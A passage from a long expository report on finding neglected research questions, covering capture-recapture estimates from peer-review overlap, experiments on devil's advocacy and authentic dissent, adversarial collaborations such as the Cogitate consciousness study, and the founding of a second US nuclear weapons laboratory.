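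Researchers seem to have rarely used capture-recapture on lists of hazards or research questions. The closest use is probably on peer reviewers' criticisms. In 2021 the NeurIPS organizers had two committees separately review the same 882 papers. Liu and colleagues applied a related estimator, which extrapolates from the number of points that only one reviewer raised and the number that exactly two raised. They concluded that one reviewer raises about 6% of the distinct issues that more reviewers from the same pool would eventually raise. Most of the issues (81%) were raised by just one reviewer each. The true share is probably higher than 6%, because many of the criticisms were wrong. But even if it were several times higher, a typical set of three or four reviewers would miss a lot of what others in the pool would have noticed. The estimate also leaves out anything that nobody in the pool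 would ever raise.

Peer review also seems to offer a real case of false reassurance. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used AI models to extract and match the problems that reviewers raised at ICLR, another large AI conference. Between the 2026 and 2027 conferences, the average overlap between two reviews of the same paper, measured against the shorter list of problems, rose from 12% to 21%. The average review raised just over seven problems in both years, but the average number shared by two reviewers rose from 0.61 to 1.10. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 85 problems per paper in 2026 and about 49 in 2027.

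Papers are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. Sets of three reviews contained slightly fewer distinct problems, 19.0 instead of 19.9, yet judging by their overlap they caught 39% of the problems instead of 23%. A more likely explanation is that the reviewers became more alike. Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. AI use may not fully explain the change, since the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The overlap figures are also uncertain because they depend on how problems are extracted and matched. When four AI models each did this for the same set of reviews, their overlap figures ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, enough to change an estimate by about a third.

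Only an independent answer key can show what a whole group of searchers missed. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that eleven AI models reviewed 200 papers and together missed 72 of 717 known flaws.

### Reading two rival reviews

A sponsor can learn from a small overlap between two reviews without using the formula. In the example with 12 shared gaps, team A missed 18 that team B found, and team B missed 28 that team A found, so neither review was close to complete and another would probably find more. The sponsor should first check that the unmatched items are real gaps, that the teams were not simply looking in different places, and that no gap was counted twice under two descriptions. The estimate of 100 gaps is much less reliable than the conclusion that there are more to find.

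A large overlap is harder to interpret. The teams may have found nearly everything, or they may have the same blind spots, and the sponsor cannot tell which from the two lists. The sponsor can reasonably infer that a third team of the same sort would not add much, which is a reason to hire a different sort of team. Suppose that the first two have found 46 gaps between them, and a third team with a different background lists 20. If 18 of those are among the 46, the formula gives 46 × 20 / 18, or about 51 gaps in all. If only 9 are, it gives about 102, and the earlier estimate of 50 was far too low. The third team has blind spots too, so even the larger number may be too small.

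A sponsor could also adapt Mills's idea of planting defects by holding back ten important questions that it knows are missing from the agenda and counting how many the reviewers raise. If they raise only four, they have probably missed more than half of the other gaps too, because questions that somebody has already thought of are likely to be the easier ones. If they raise all ten, they are good at finding questions the sponsor could have listed itself, but they may still have missed harder ones.

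## Experiments on dissent, devil's advocates and independent teams

A small overlap between two reviews shows that there is more to find. One old suggestion for getting people to find it is to make them disagree. Since the 1970s, psychologists and management researchers have tried this on small groups, often of students, who typically spend an hour or two on a problem set by the experimenter. Other researchers have given separate teams the same problem and compared their answers. Both kinds of experiment can show whether a search gets wider, but nobody has used them to look for a question that a whole field had missed.

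### Assigning someone to disagree

Managers can build disagreement into planning in two main ways. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup writes a plan and another criticizes it, without having to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the second subgroup lists the assumptions behind the first plan, reverses them, and writes a rival plan based on the opposite assumptions. The two sides debate until they agree on a set of assumptions, then write a final plan from those.

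In theory, dialectical inquiry looks better suited to finding missing questions. A group applying it to the ten imaginary safety papers that Bowkis and colleagues describe would negate the theory all ten share, and somebody would soon ask for a test of that theory. But someone in the group first has to notice that the theory is an assumption and write it down, which is hard if everyone believes it.

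Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making*, had groups of MBA students analyze a business case by dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, where everyone speaks freely and tries to agree. Judges rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions it had brought out. Both of the first two methods beat consensus on each rating, and dialectical inquiry beat devil's advocacy on assumptions. But students in the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the decision.

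Three years later, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared groups with their own members. Groups that used either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Beating the average member is a fairly low standard, since a group can do it by listening to its best member.

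In 1990, Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of the experiments, which had produced conflicting results. Devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. Comparisons of dialectical inquiry with the expert approach and with devil's advocacy were inconclusive.

Later work has not settled which method is better. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with a business simulation in place of the case, using sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Groups that used dialectical inquiry spent more on plant and on research and development, and participants liked the conflict methods more than consensus, the reverse of the 1986 result. The evidence is thin, with only two groups of managers per method, and higher spending does not show that a plan is better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity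 in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) studied 25 groups on a loosely defined planning task. Devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions this time but took longer.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Richard Mason introduced dialectical inquiry. Cases from organizations support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favor devil's advocacy. Fjermestad notes that managers led the process in the organizations but not in the experiments. Case studies often lack a comparison group, so it is hard to know what the same managers would have produced without the method.

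The ratings of assumptions are the closest these experiments come to measuring missing questions. They depend on the judges' ability to recognize a good assumption, so they provide little information about assumptions that the judges share with the groups.

### Dissenters who mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that people listen differently to a devil's advocate because the advocate was asked to argue. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives a first-person account of two experiments on this question.

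In the first experiment, groups of four people, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They chose among eight award bands, and every participant favored less than $150,000. The experimenters had written all the other members' messages in advance. In some groups, one member argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical.

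Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting what they already believed.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared three kinds of devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. Participants did not know the first advocate's real opinion, knew that the second disagreed with the assigned position, and knew that the third believed it. After eight rounds of discussing a management problem, participants wrote down as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led them to more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate who believed the assigned position did no better than the other two.

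The "authentic" dissenter's arguments were also scripted and typed in by an accomplice, so the only difference was what participants believed about the person arguing. The experiments therefore suggest that people think harder when they believe a dissenter is sincere. They can't measure the other advantage of a real opponent, who may know things the group does not and raise points nobody would script. That second advantage is probably more important for an agenda with something missing. For funders, the result still suggests that a sincere critic may lose some influence when introduced as the official critic. An AI system told to play the critic may have less influence for the same reason.

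In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) asked 201 employees and managers which option they favored in a decision, then formed groups of three who either all agreed or split two to one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Here too, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to counter groups' tendency to look for information that supports their favorite option. Confidence seems to have been part of the reason.

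Devil's advocates sometimes help. In the experiment reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, each team member held information that the others lacked. Having a devil's advocate improved the teams' decisions but increased personal friction. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several rounds. Groups that had both mixed opinions and a devil's advocate were less inclined to stick with a losing choice. Perhaps an assigned critic is most useful when someone in the group already has doubts and needs an opening to voice them.

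### When the group already holds the answer

The most informative experiment on real disagreement is in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006). Groups of three students, 447 in all, acted as an airline's hiring committee and chose one of four pilots. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. Of 71 students who saw all the attributes, 87% chose C.

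In most groups, however, each member saw only six attributes per candidate. All three members saw every good point of the weaker candidates, but the experimenters divided the bad points among them, two to each person. They did roughly the opposite for C. Each member therefore saw three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each rival. In a test with 83 students who saw only such partial sheets, 11% chose C. The group had all the information, but members could combine it only by discussing it. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

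The researchers discarded 14 groups because of problems with the videotapes. The other 135 did as follows:

| What the members knew and preferred before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All saw the full information | 19 | 100% |
| Partial information, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Partial information, disagreed, nobody preferred C | 46 | 26% |
| Partial information, disagreed, one preferred C | 42 | 62% |

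Disagreement seems to help even when everyone is wrong, but the evidence for this is shaky. Only 7% of the 28 like-minded groups chose C, the correct choice, compared with 26% of the groups that disagreed. If one more like-minded group had chosen C, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a similar comparison by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, split groups did no better than groups in agreement (12% against 24%). There is much stronger evidence that groups benefit from having one member who already prefers C, although the experimenters could not assign people to that role entirely at random, so those who saw C's merits on partial information may have been better judges.

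The videotapes suggest that disagreement helped by getting groups to talk longer and share more information. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the information instead of 54%. One like-minded group mentioned none, because its members stopped once they found that their preferences matched. Groups with a supporter of C did not talk longer or bring up more information than other split groups, so their advantage probably came from having someone argue for C in particular. For a research agenda, this favors a critic who already has a neglected question in mind over a general instruction to argue more.

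The experiment also shows that a meeting can miss the right answer even when the people in it have all the information. When group members disagreed but none of them favored the right answer, C, three quarters of the groups still missed it. Ariane 5's planners and software engineers also had the necessary information between them, but nobody put it together.

A sponsor could avoid some of this loss by asking people separately before they meet. If each of three people has an 11% chance of naming C, and they choose independently, the chance that at least one names it is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. If someone does, C goes on the list even though nobody yet knows it is the right choice, and that achieves most of what a sponsor needs to improve an agenda's coverage.

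### Disagreement in working teams

The students were mostly dealing with people they would not have to work with again. Research on teams that do work together is less encouraging. Yuan, Yin and Sun (2026), in *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, combined 211 samples with data on both performance and how much members disagreed about the task. The average correlation was −0.09, so teams that reported more disagreement did very slightly worse. Earlier meta-analyses found average correlations of −0.23 (in 2003, from 25 samples) and −0.01 (in 2012, from 95). The correlation varies widely between settings, and Yuan and colleagues estimate that it lies between −0.48 and +0.30 in 80% of them.

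A correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variance in team performance, and it can't show that disagreement made teams perform worse, because failing teams have more to argue about. Two of Yuan and colleagues' findings fit the idea that poor performance leads to disagreement. The correlation was more negative when members rated their own performance and when researchers measured disagreement and performance at the same time. It was also more negative in samples where disagreement about the work tended to come with personal hostility.

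Top managers seem to handle dissent badly. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018) combined evidence from 78 articles in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* and concluded that disagreement over strategy strains relationships and disrupts the exchange of information. The pilot experiment found the opposite. One plausible reason is that executives, like the heads of rival research programs, have budgets and careers at stake, while the students arguing about an imaginary pilot could lose at most a chance in a raffle for a music voucher.

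In *Minority dissent and team innovation* (2001), De Dreu and West studied self-managed and cross-functional teams. Teams with more minority dissent produced more innovations, but only when members participated heavily in decisions. Dissenters seem to add little when they are left out of decisions, which may limit the value of outside critics who only submit a report.

### Separate teams with the same question

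Teams that work separately can disagree without personal conflict. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same data on professional soccer and asked them whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs about the answer explained little of the variation.

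The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Working alone, any of them would have published one estimate, with a margin of error that reflected chance in the data but not the team's own choices. Whether to adjust for a player's position or league can seem like a technical detail until another team chooses differently and gets a different answer, which makes the choice a question that someone can study.

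In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (2020), Justin Landy and colleagues had up to fifteen teams separately design experiments to test the same five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. More than 15,000 people took part. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' designs produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest spread, the effects ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. The teams' skill explained almost none of this variation. The combined results supported two of the hypotheses.

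One hypothesis was that an extreme opening offer in a negotiation reduces trust. To test it, a team has to decide what the parties are bargaining over, how extreme the offer should be and how to measure trust. A single team makes these choices once and may then report a finding about extreme offers in general. When several teams get conflicting results, they have reason to ask which choices matter, a question few would have put on their agenda beforehand.

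Comparing independent teams' results can't reveal a choice that all the teams made or that someone made for them. The soccer data did not include the number of fouls each player committed, so none of the 29 teams could check whether referees punished the same conduct differently. The organizers had also chosen to look for bias in red cards.

### From a set problem to an open agenda

All these experiments gave people a bounded problem. In the hidden profile, everybody knew that C was one of four candidates. The hidden profile is therefore a reasonable model of an unworked question, and a fair model of a disputed one, where it matters whether anyone in the room takes the minority view seriously. An unseen question would be more like a fifth pilot who never applied, or a fact that was on nobody's sheet, which the group could not have found by pooling what its members knew.

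Nemeth's second experiment comes closer to testing discovery, because participants had to think up their own solutions. But a solution that is new to four people discussing a management problem may already be in textbooks. A discovery for a research agenda has to be new to specialists and prove important, and the experimenters had no reason to check for either.

Another difference is that a session in the pilot experiment took about 100 minutes, while the people who run a research agenda may argue with the same critics for years. In a preliminary analysis of studies that measured conflict more than once, Yuan and colleagues found that the link between personal conflict and poor performance grew stronger over time. The brief experiments could therefore overstate the value of a standing critic. They could also understate it, because a critic who stays for years can learn the field well enough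 to notice what a newcomer would miss.

An experimenter could test dissent more directly by removing known questions from a research agenda and counting how many of them different groups of researchers recover. Some groups would include a sincere opponent of the agenda, some a devil's advocate and some neither, while other researchers would work alone and pool their lists at the end. None of the experiments above did this, so the case for using dissent to fill out an agenda still rests on experiments with hiring committees, injury claims and business cases.

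## Adversarial collaborations: what completed ones brought to light

Unlike the groups in those experiments, who argued about problems somebody else had set, researchers in an adversarial collaboration argue about their own field, often after years of criticizing one another in print, and they have to produce a study. The few completed collaborations are therefore some evidence of what organized disagreement turns up in real research.

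### How the method developed

In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting opposite results on whether people need a say in setting their own goals. Latham found that goals assigned by someone else worked just as well, and Erez found that they worked worse. Edwin Locke, a colleague of both, mediated while they designed experiments together, and the three published the results in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters had presented the assigned goals. Latham's instructions gave people a reason for the goal, while Erez's only stated it.

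Kahneman did not know about that study when he developed his own version. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he traces the idea to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, over the role of attention in a visual effect they were both studying. One of them would design an experiment, and the other would agree in advance that a certain result would contradict their own theory. When that result came out, the loser would find a reason within minutes why it was compatible with the theory after all. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Once a result is known, it is fairly easy to find a small change to the theory that accommodates it, and much harder to think of that change beforehand.

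A later dispute was about whether people regret the things they did more than the things they failed to do. Kahneman had argued that they do, but Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they had not done. Kahneman replied that this was a wistful, almost pleasant feeling, not the sharp kind of regret. The three ran an experiment together and found that long-term regret was mostly wistful but sometimes intense, so neither side had been entirely right. They had been using one word for two feelings, and now had a reason to study the feelings separately.

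The next collaboration, published in 2001, produced a written protocol. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about the conjunction effect, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if the question were put in terms of how many such women out of a hundred. Each badly wanted to win and didn't entirely trust the other, so they asked Barbara Mellers to act as arbiter. A collaboration now usually goes roughly like this:

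1. The two sides state their dispute in a form that data could bear on. They often discover at this point that they have been defining or measuring things differently.
2. They choose an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter helps to settle arguments over the design and keeps records, because people later disagree about what they promised.
3. Each side puts its predictions in writing before any data come in.
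4. They run the study, preferably with neutral people collecting and analyzing the data. Kahneman's protocol makes both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and allows each to propose another experiment once the results are in.
5. They publish together whatever the result.

The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, where Clark helps scholars through these steps, according to a post by Clark and Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*. *Keep your enemies close* gives the argument behind the project, which is that open-science rules, such as registering an analysis in advance, do not stop researchers from choosing the definition of a concept that most favors their own theory, but an opponent who has to approve the definition might.

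Kahneman thinks theorists are not fully aware of how much they favor their own theories when they choose experiments. The experiments that would count against a theory don't occur to them or don't seem interesting, and an adversary pushes for those experiments. All three of Kahneman's empirical collaborations had messy results, and in each, both sides had made wrong predictions. He came to think this was a good outcome.

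Adversarial collaboration therefore seems able to find missing questions as well as settle old ones, though the extent to which it does so depends on what the participants found.

### What the participants report

The best evidence on participants' experience comes from Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They searched for every published adversarial collaboration in 2022, added a few others they knew of, and identified 18 projects and 87 people to contact. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied, including three arbiters.

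Of the 29 people asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, ten reported a change, seven reported none and twelve gave a complicated answer. One wrote that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody said that the results favored the opponent, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. But 27 would do it again, though nine of those had conditions, such as being careful about whom they worked with. Most rated the work as better than their other publications, and nobody rated it worse.

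These figures probably make the method look better than it is. All the respondents came from projects that had been published or were close to it, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The ratings are the participants' own. Two of the three people who ran the survey had founded the project that promotes the method. Isch and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems. They suggest that the lack of losers may be because people who expect to lose refuse to take part, because those whose theories did badly didn't answer the survey, or because the results really were mixed. Motivated reasoning could also explain it, as Kahneman's experience with Treisman would predict.

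The individual comments are more useful than the percentages for finding what a study left out. One participant admitted of one omission, "We should have measured this (but didn't)". Another said that a decision in their own team's analysis was partly responsible for a drastic contradiction with the existing model. A third valued having to justify every choice, because it showed which ones would look arbitrary to another team. The arbiters could see what each team would have done alone, and how those choices would have led to confident and contradictory results. Several participants came away more skeptical of behavioral science in general.

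So collaborators do notice things missing from their own designs. Their comments are about measures, definitions and analyses, which fits the earlier experiments in which independent teams made different choices with the same data or hypothesis. The survey didn't cover whether anyone had found a new question for the field, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Two laboratories and a failed replication

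One of the 18 projects was a search for overlooked causes. Psychologists have long known that people favor their own group even if the group is meaningless. In the standard experiment, researchers assign people to groups at random and ask them to divide points between a member of their own group and a member of the other by choosing one of 13 fixed pairs of numbers. In one classic version, the pairs run from 7 points for their own group and 1 for the other to 19 for their own and 25 for the other. A person who picks the first pair instead of the last gives up 12 points for their own group so that it gets more than the other.

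*Addressing Replicability Concerns via Adversarial Collaboration* (Kerr, 2017) describes a project that began with a failure to reproduce this effect. The collaborators' earlier studies had disagreed, and when they compared their methods they found three differences that might matter: whether participants were alone or with other people, whether the instructions were spoken or written, and whether the study took place in the United States or Australia. They then ran a study that varied all three, with 412 students at one American and one Australian university. The psychologist Norbert Kerr and his colleagues published it in 2018, and its title describes the result as "discovering hidden moderators", meaning previously unrecognized conditions that change the size of an effect.

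Before the failure, a researcher had little reason to ask whether it matters if participants sit alone. Comparing the two procedures raised that question, and a joint experiment could then test it. A single laboratory repeating its own procedure would have kept getting its own result. This is probably the clearest example of a collaboration adding questions to an agenda, although the paper appeared about 25 years after the team collected the data in September and October 1993.

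The team drew its three candidates from differences between the laboratories, so the list could not include anything both did in the same way. Both samples in the new study were students from large introductory psychology classes, and both sites used the same point-allocation task. If the effect depends on using students, or if the task is a poor measure of real prejudice, neither side would have learned it from the other. The comparison between countries is also weak, because the team could not assign participants to a nationality and the two universities differ in many ways besides their country.

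Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) later took up some of the remaining questions, asking how common the effect is across cultures and whether it is related to people's bias toward groups that matter to them in real life, such as family and nation. The second question is about the task itself, which the researchers in the earlier dispute had taken for granted.

### A contest between two theories of consciousness

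The largest adversarial collaboration so far studied how brain activity gives rise to conscious experience. Mudrik (2025) describes a finding that the methods researchers choose predict which theory their study will support, regardless of the results. Each camp had been running the kind of experiment that tended to support its own theory, a problem that an adversary might be expected to fix.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the work of the Cogitate consortium, a group of researchers with no stake in either theory they tested. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably toward the back of the cerebral cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT),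 people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this process. Supporters of GNWT call the sudden amplification that starts the broadcast "ignition".

The organizers began planning in 2018, and supporters of both theories helped design the experiment. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the predictions, and the group agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. The theorists took no part in collecting or analyzing the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which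 tracks the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

The two sides made different predictions about three things:

| | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from GNWT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about what a person sees | Best read from the back of the cortex; the front adds nothing | Readable from the prefrontal cortex as well | Researchers could tell faces from objects in both areas, but the direction a face was turned almost only at the back |
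| What happens while a picture stays on the screen | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasted, though information about direction faded; the front had the first burst but not the second |
| Which areas synchronize | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is there | The prefrontal cortex and the areas specialized for faces or objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither; a further measure found the brief links that GNWT predicts |

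The result in the second row was the worst for GNWT. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded both bursts. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain this, because the same method found the pattern in visual areas, and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the pictures appeared. The main failure for IIT was the missing synchrony at the back of the brain. This evidence is weaker, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

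Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner, and told readers to weigh the evidence for themselves. Supporters of both theories found encouragement in it. In their part of the paper's supplementary discussion, IIT's proponents counted the first two predictions as confirmed and said the third quite possibly failed because there were too few electrodes. *GNW theoretical framework*, a response from the other camp, stresses that several of the analyses validate key predictions of GNWT, including the burst when a picture appears. This is another example of Kahneman's 15 points. Fixing the predictions beforehand did not prevent it, but the agreed criteria let everyone else see which predictions had failed.

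To find places where the theories disagreed, the consortium's members also had to ask each side how an experience is kept going over time, a question that Ferrante and colleagues describe as previously unexplored. The results left supporters of each theory with a specific gap to explain. If, after half a second, the back of the brain no longer represents which way a face is turned, how does the person go on seeing it turned that way? And does the prefrontal cortex handle everything a person is conscious of, or only abstract features such as categories?

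### The dispute over the result

The collaboration was meant to replace the usual quarrels but was drawn into one. Zimmer (2025) reports in the *New York Times* that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and argued that the organizers had not specified carefully enough where in the brain they would test each prediction. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called IIT pseudoscience and said the experiment did not test the theory's fundamental claims. IIT's supporters replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

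The critics have a case on the narrower point that the experiments did not test the core of each theory, and the organizers largely concede it. Ferrante and colleagues say that this mathematical or computational core is difficult to test directly, so they tested proposals about which brain areas are involved. A theorist could respond to bad results by changing the proposed areas and keeping the core. In Lakatos's terms, the collaboration tested each program's protective belt of lesser hypotheses but not its hard core.

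Snyder, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *Adversarial collaborations*, a one-page comment in *Nature*, insisting that all theories must be subject to critical evaluation. The psychologist Joel Snyder had already told Zimmer that other theories could have generated the same predictions, so the experiment was not a precise test of either theory. The organizers do not seem to have published a reply, but they explain in their paper that they chose these two theories because both feature prominently in the research literature. They also accept that other theories share some of the predictions, and treat this partly as an advantage. Some higher-order theories, for example, hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what people see, so the poor results there count against them too.

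Both sides are right, because a shared prediction is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If five theories all predict a signal, its absence counts against all five, but its presence doesn't show which one is true. The failed predictions in Cogitate were useful, while the successful ones did less to support IIT or GNWT in particular.

### Two theories out of 22, or 200

The choice of theories affects coverage more than either camp's score does. In PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, the philosopher Tim Bayne mentions a 2022 review he wrote with Anil Seth that lists 22 theories based on the biology of the brain. Zimmer cites a 2021 survey that found 29. Robert Kuhn, using looser criteria, counted more than 200 in 2024.

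With 22 theories there are 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 possible pairs, and with 200 there are 19,900. Nobody needs to test every pair, because one result can count against all the theories that made the same prediction. But Cogitate tested only one pair and took seven years from its first plans to its main paper.

The bigger problem is that the organizers chose the most prominent theories. That makes sense for settling the arguments that occupy the most people, but it is nearly the opposite of what someone looking for neglected questions would do. A theory with three supporters and no laboratory is unlikely to be included, and any question that only that theory points to is then left out too. A collaboration also needs two camps that are each willing to spend years on it, and a neglected question, such as how heavy use of AI affects people's skills, may not have even one.

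Later work from the program helps somewhat. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, set out a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from more places. That should deal with the missing electrodes, but it adds no theories. The open data may do more for coverage. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* and *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* describe recordings that other researchers, including supporters of theories that had no part in the design, can use to answer their own questions, as long as those questions don't need a stimulus or measurement that the experiments left out.

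### What both sides take for granted

Adversaries check each other's assumptions only where they differ, as Longino argues of critics in general. In Cogitate, all the agreed predictions were about the cerebral cortex. Some neuroscientists, among them Mark Solms, trace consciousness to the brainstem, but neither camp had any reason to argue for testing that. The participants also saw every picture clearly, so the main experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious perception. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge the possible objection that they were tracking how the brain processes pictures rather than consciousness. They answer that the aim was to challenge the two theories, and that clear pictures do this better because nobody can blame a failed prediction on a weak signal. This is a good answer to the question the collaboration asked, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks the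 field has been measuring the wrong thing.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the usual lesson drawn from Cogitate, that the theories are too vague or too well defended, matters less than a lesson about measurement, since several theories rely on the same brain signals. This criticism came from outside the collaboration, after it had finished.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, connects the method with severe testing. Roughly, a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Adversaries are good at making tests severe because each wants the other's claim to face a real chance of failing, but someone must first have stated the claim. Isch and colleagues also report that collaborations work best when there is "a genuine, well-defined disagreement". Disputed questions fit that description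 well. But a question nobody has noticed has no camps yet, so it can come up only as a by-product, as the question about how experience lasts did in Cogitate.

A sponsor can still get more out of the method by choosing the adversaries differently. In the example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If two researchers who wrote these papers disagree about whose honesty test is better, a collaboration between them could improve both tests without questioning the theory. A collaboration between one of them and a researcher who rejects the theory would have to start by addressing it. But people who disagree more deeply will find it harder to agree on a test, and forecasters who differ over the risk from AI have run into this kind of difficulty.

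Under the protocol, the arbiter could also list the untested claims that both sides accept, and the joint paper could include the list. Arbiters already see both sides' choices and are the only people in the project with no position to defend. But these claims are easy to miss because nobody argues about them, and an arbiter trained in the same field may well accept them too, so a second outsider from another field could make the list instead.

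AI systems might make adversarial collaborations easier to run. Tetlock and his collaborators used large language models to organize the arguments of two opposing sides and propose experiments. The two sides disagreed about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when the faces belong to minorities from their own community. They had already set out this disagreement in a scientific journal, so the models did not have to identify it.

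## Historical cases: rival institutions and paid critics

An adversarial collaboration usually ends when the paper comes out. A rival institution can last for decades, and a critic with a steady income can keep going for years, so both have more time to notice what an agenda leaves out. The five cases below are a selected sample because they are famous. Historians write about critics who caused a stir or turned out to be right. A second laboratory that found nothing new, or a paid critic whom everyone ignored, probably left few records and was never the subject of a book. The cases can therefore show how rivals and critics came to be heard and what they overlooked, but not how often such arrangements work. Much of the record also comes from participants with reputations to protect.

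### A second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. One of its physicists, Edward Teller, was more interested in the hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful. After the war he kept arguing for it from the University of Chicago, with little success, according to *A Short History of the Laboratory* (Science & Technology Review, 1998). Everyone in the field knew about the idea. In 1949 the scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons, opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. President Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test.

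Teller also wanted a second laboratory, which the commission did not think it needed. In the popular version, Teller won the argument by briefing the Secretary of Defense in March 1952. Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) objects that nobody could simply walk into that office, and credits the scientist David Griggs with getting Teller the meeting. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, had promised to back the idea. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, on 2 September 1952. The commission paid for it, and the University of California managed both laboratories.

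By then Los Alamos was far ahead on the hydrogen bomb. It tested the first full-scale device two months later, while Livermore's first nuclear test, in March 1953, fizzled. The new laboratory therefore contributed little to the question Teller had complained about.

The rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore was more useful on the question of warhead size. In 1956 the Navy was considering putting ballistic missiles on submarines, but the missile it had in mind was huge because the warhead was heavy. At a summer study that year, Livermore's Edward Teller predicted that a warhead of about a megaton could soon fit on a much smaller missile. Los Alamos's representative was more cautious. In 1957 Livermore got the job of designing the warhead, and the first submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in 1960. Science & Technology Review (2002), Livermore's own magazine, quotes a laboratory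 official calling Polaris "a turning point in nuclear weapon design".

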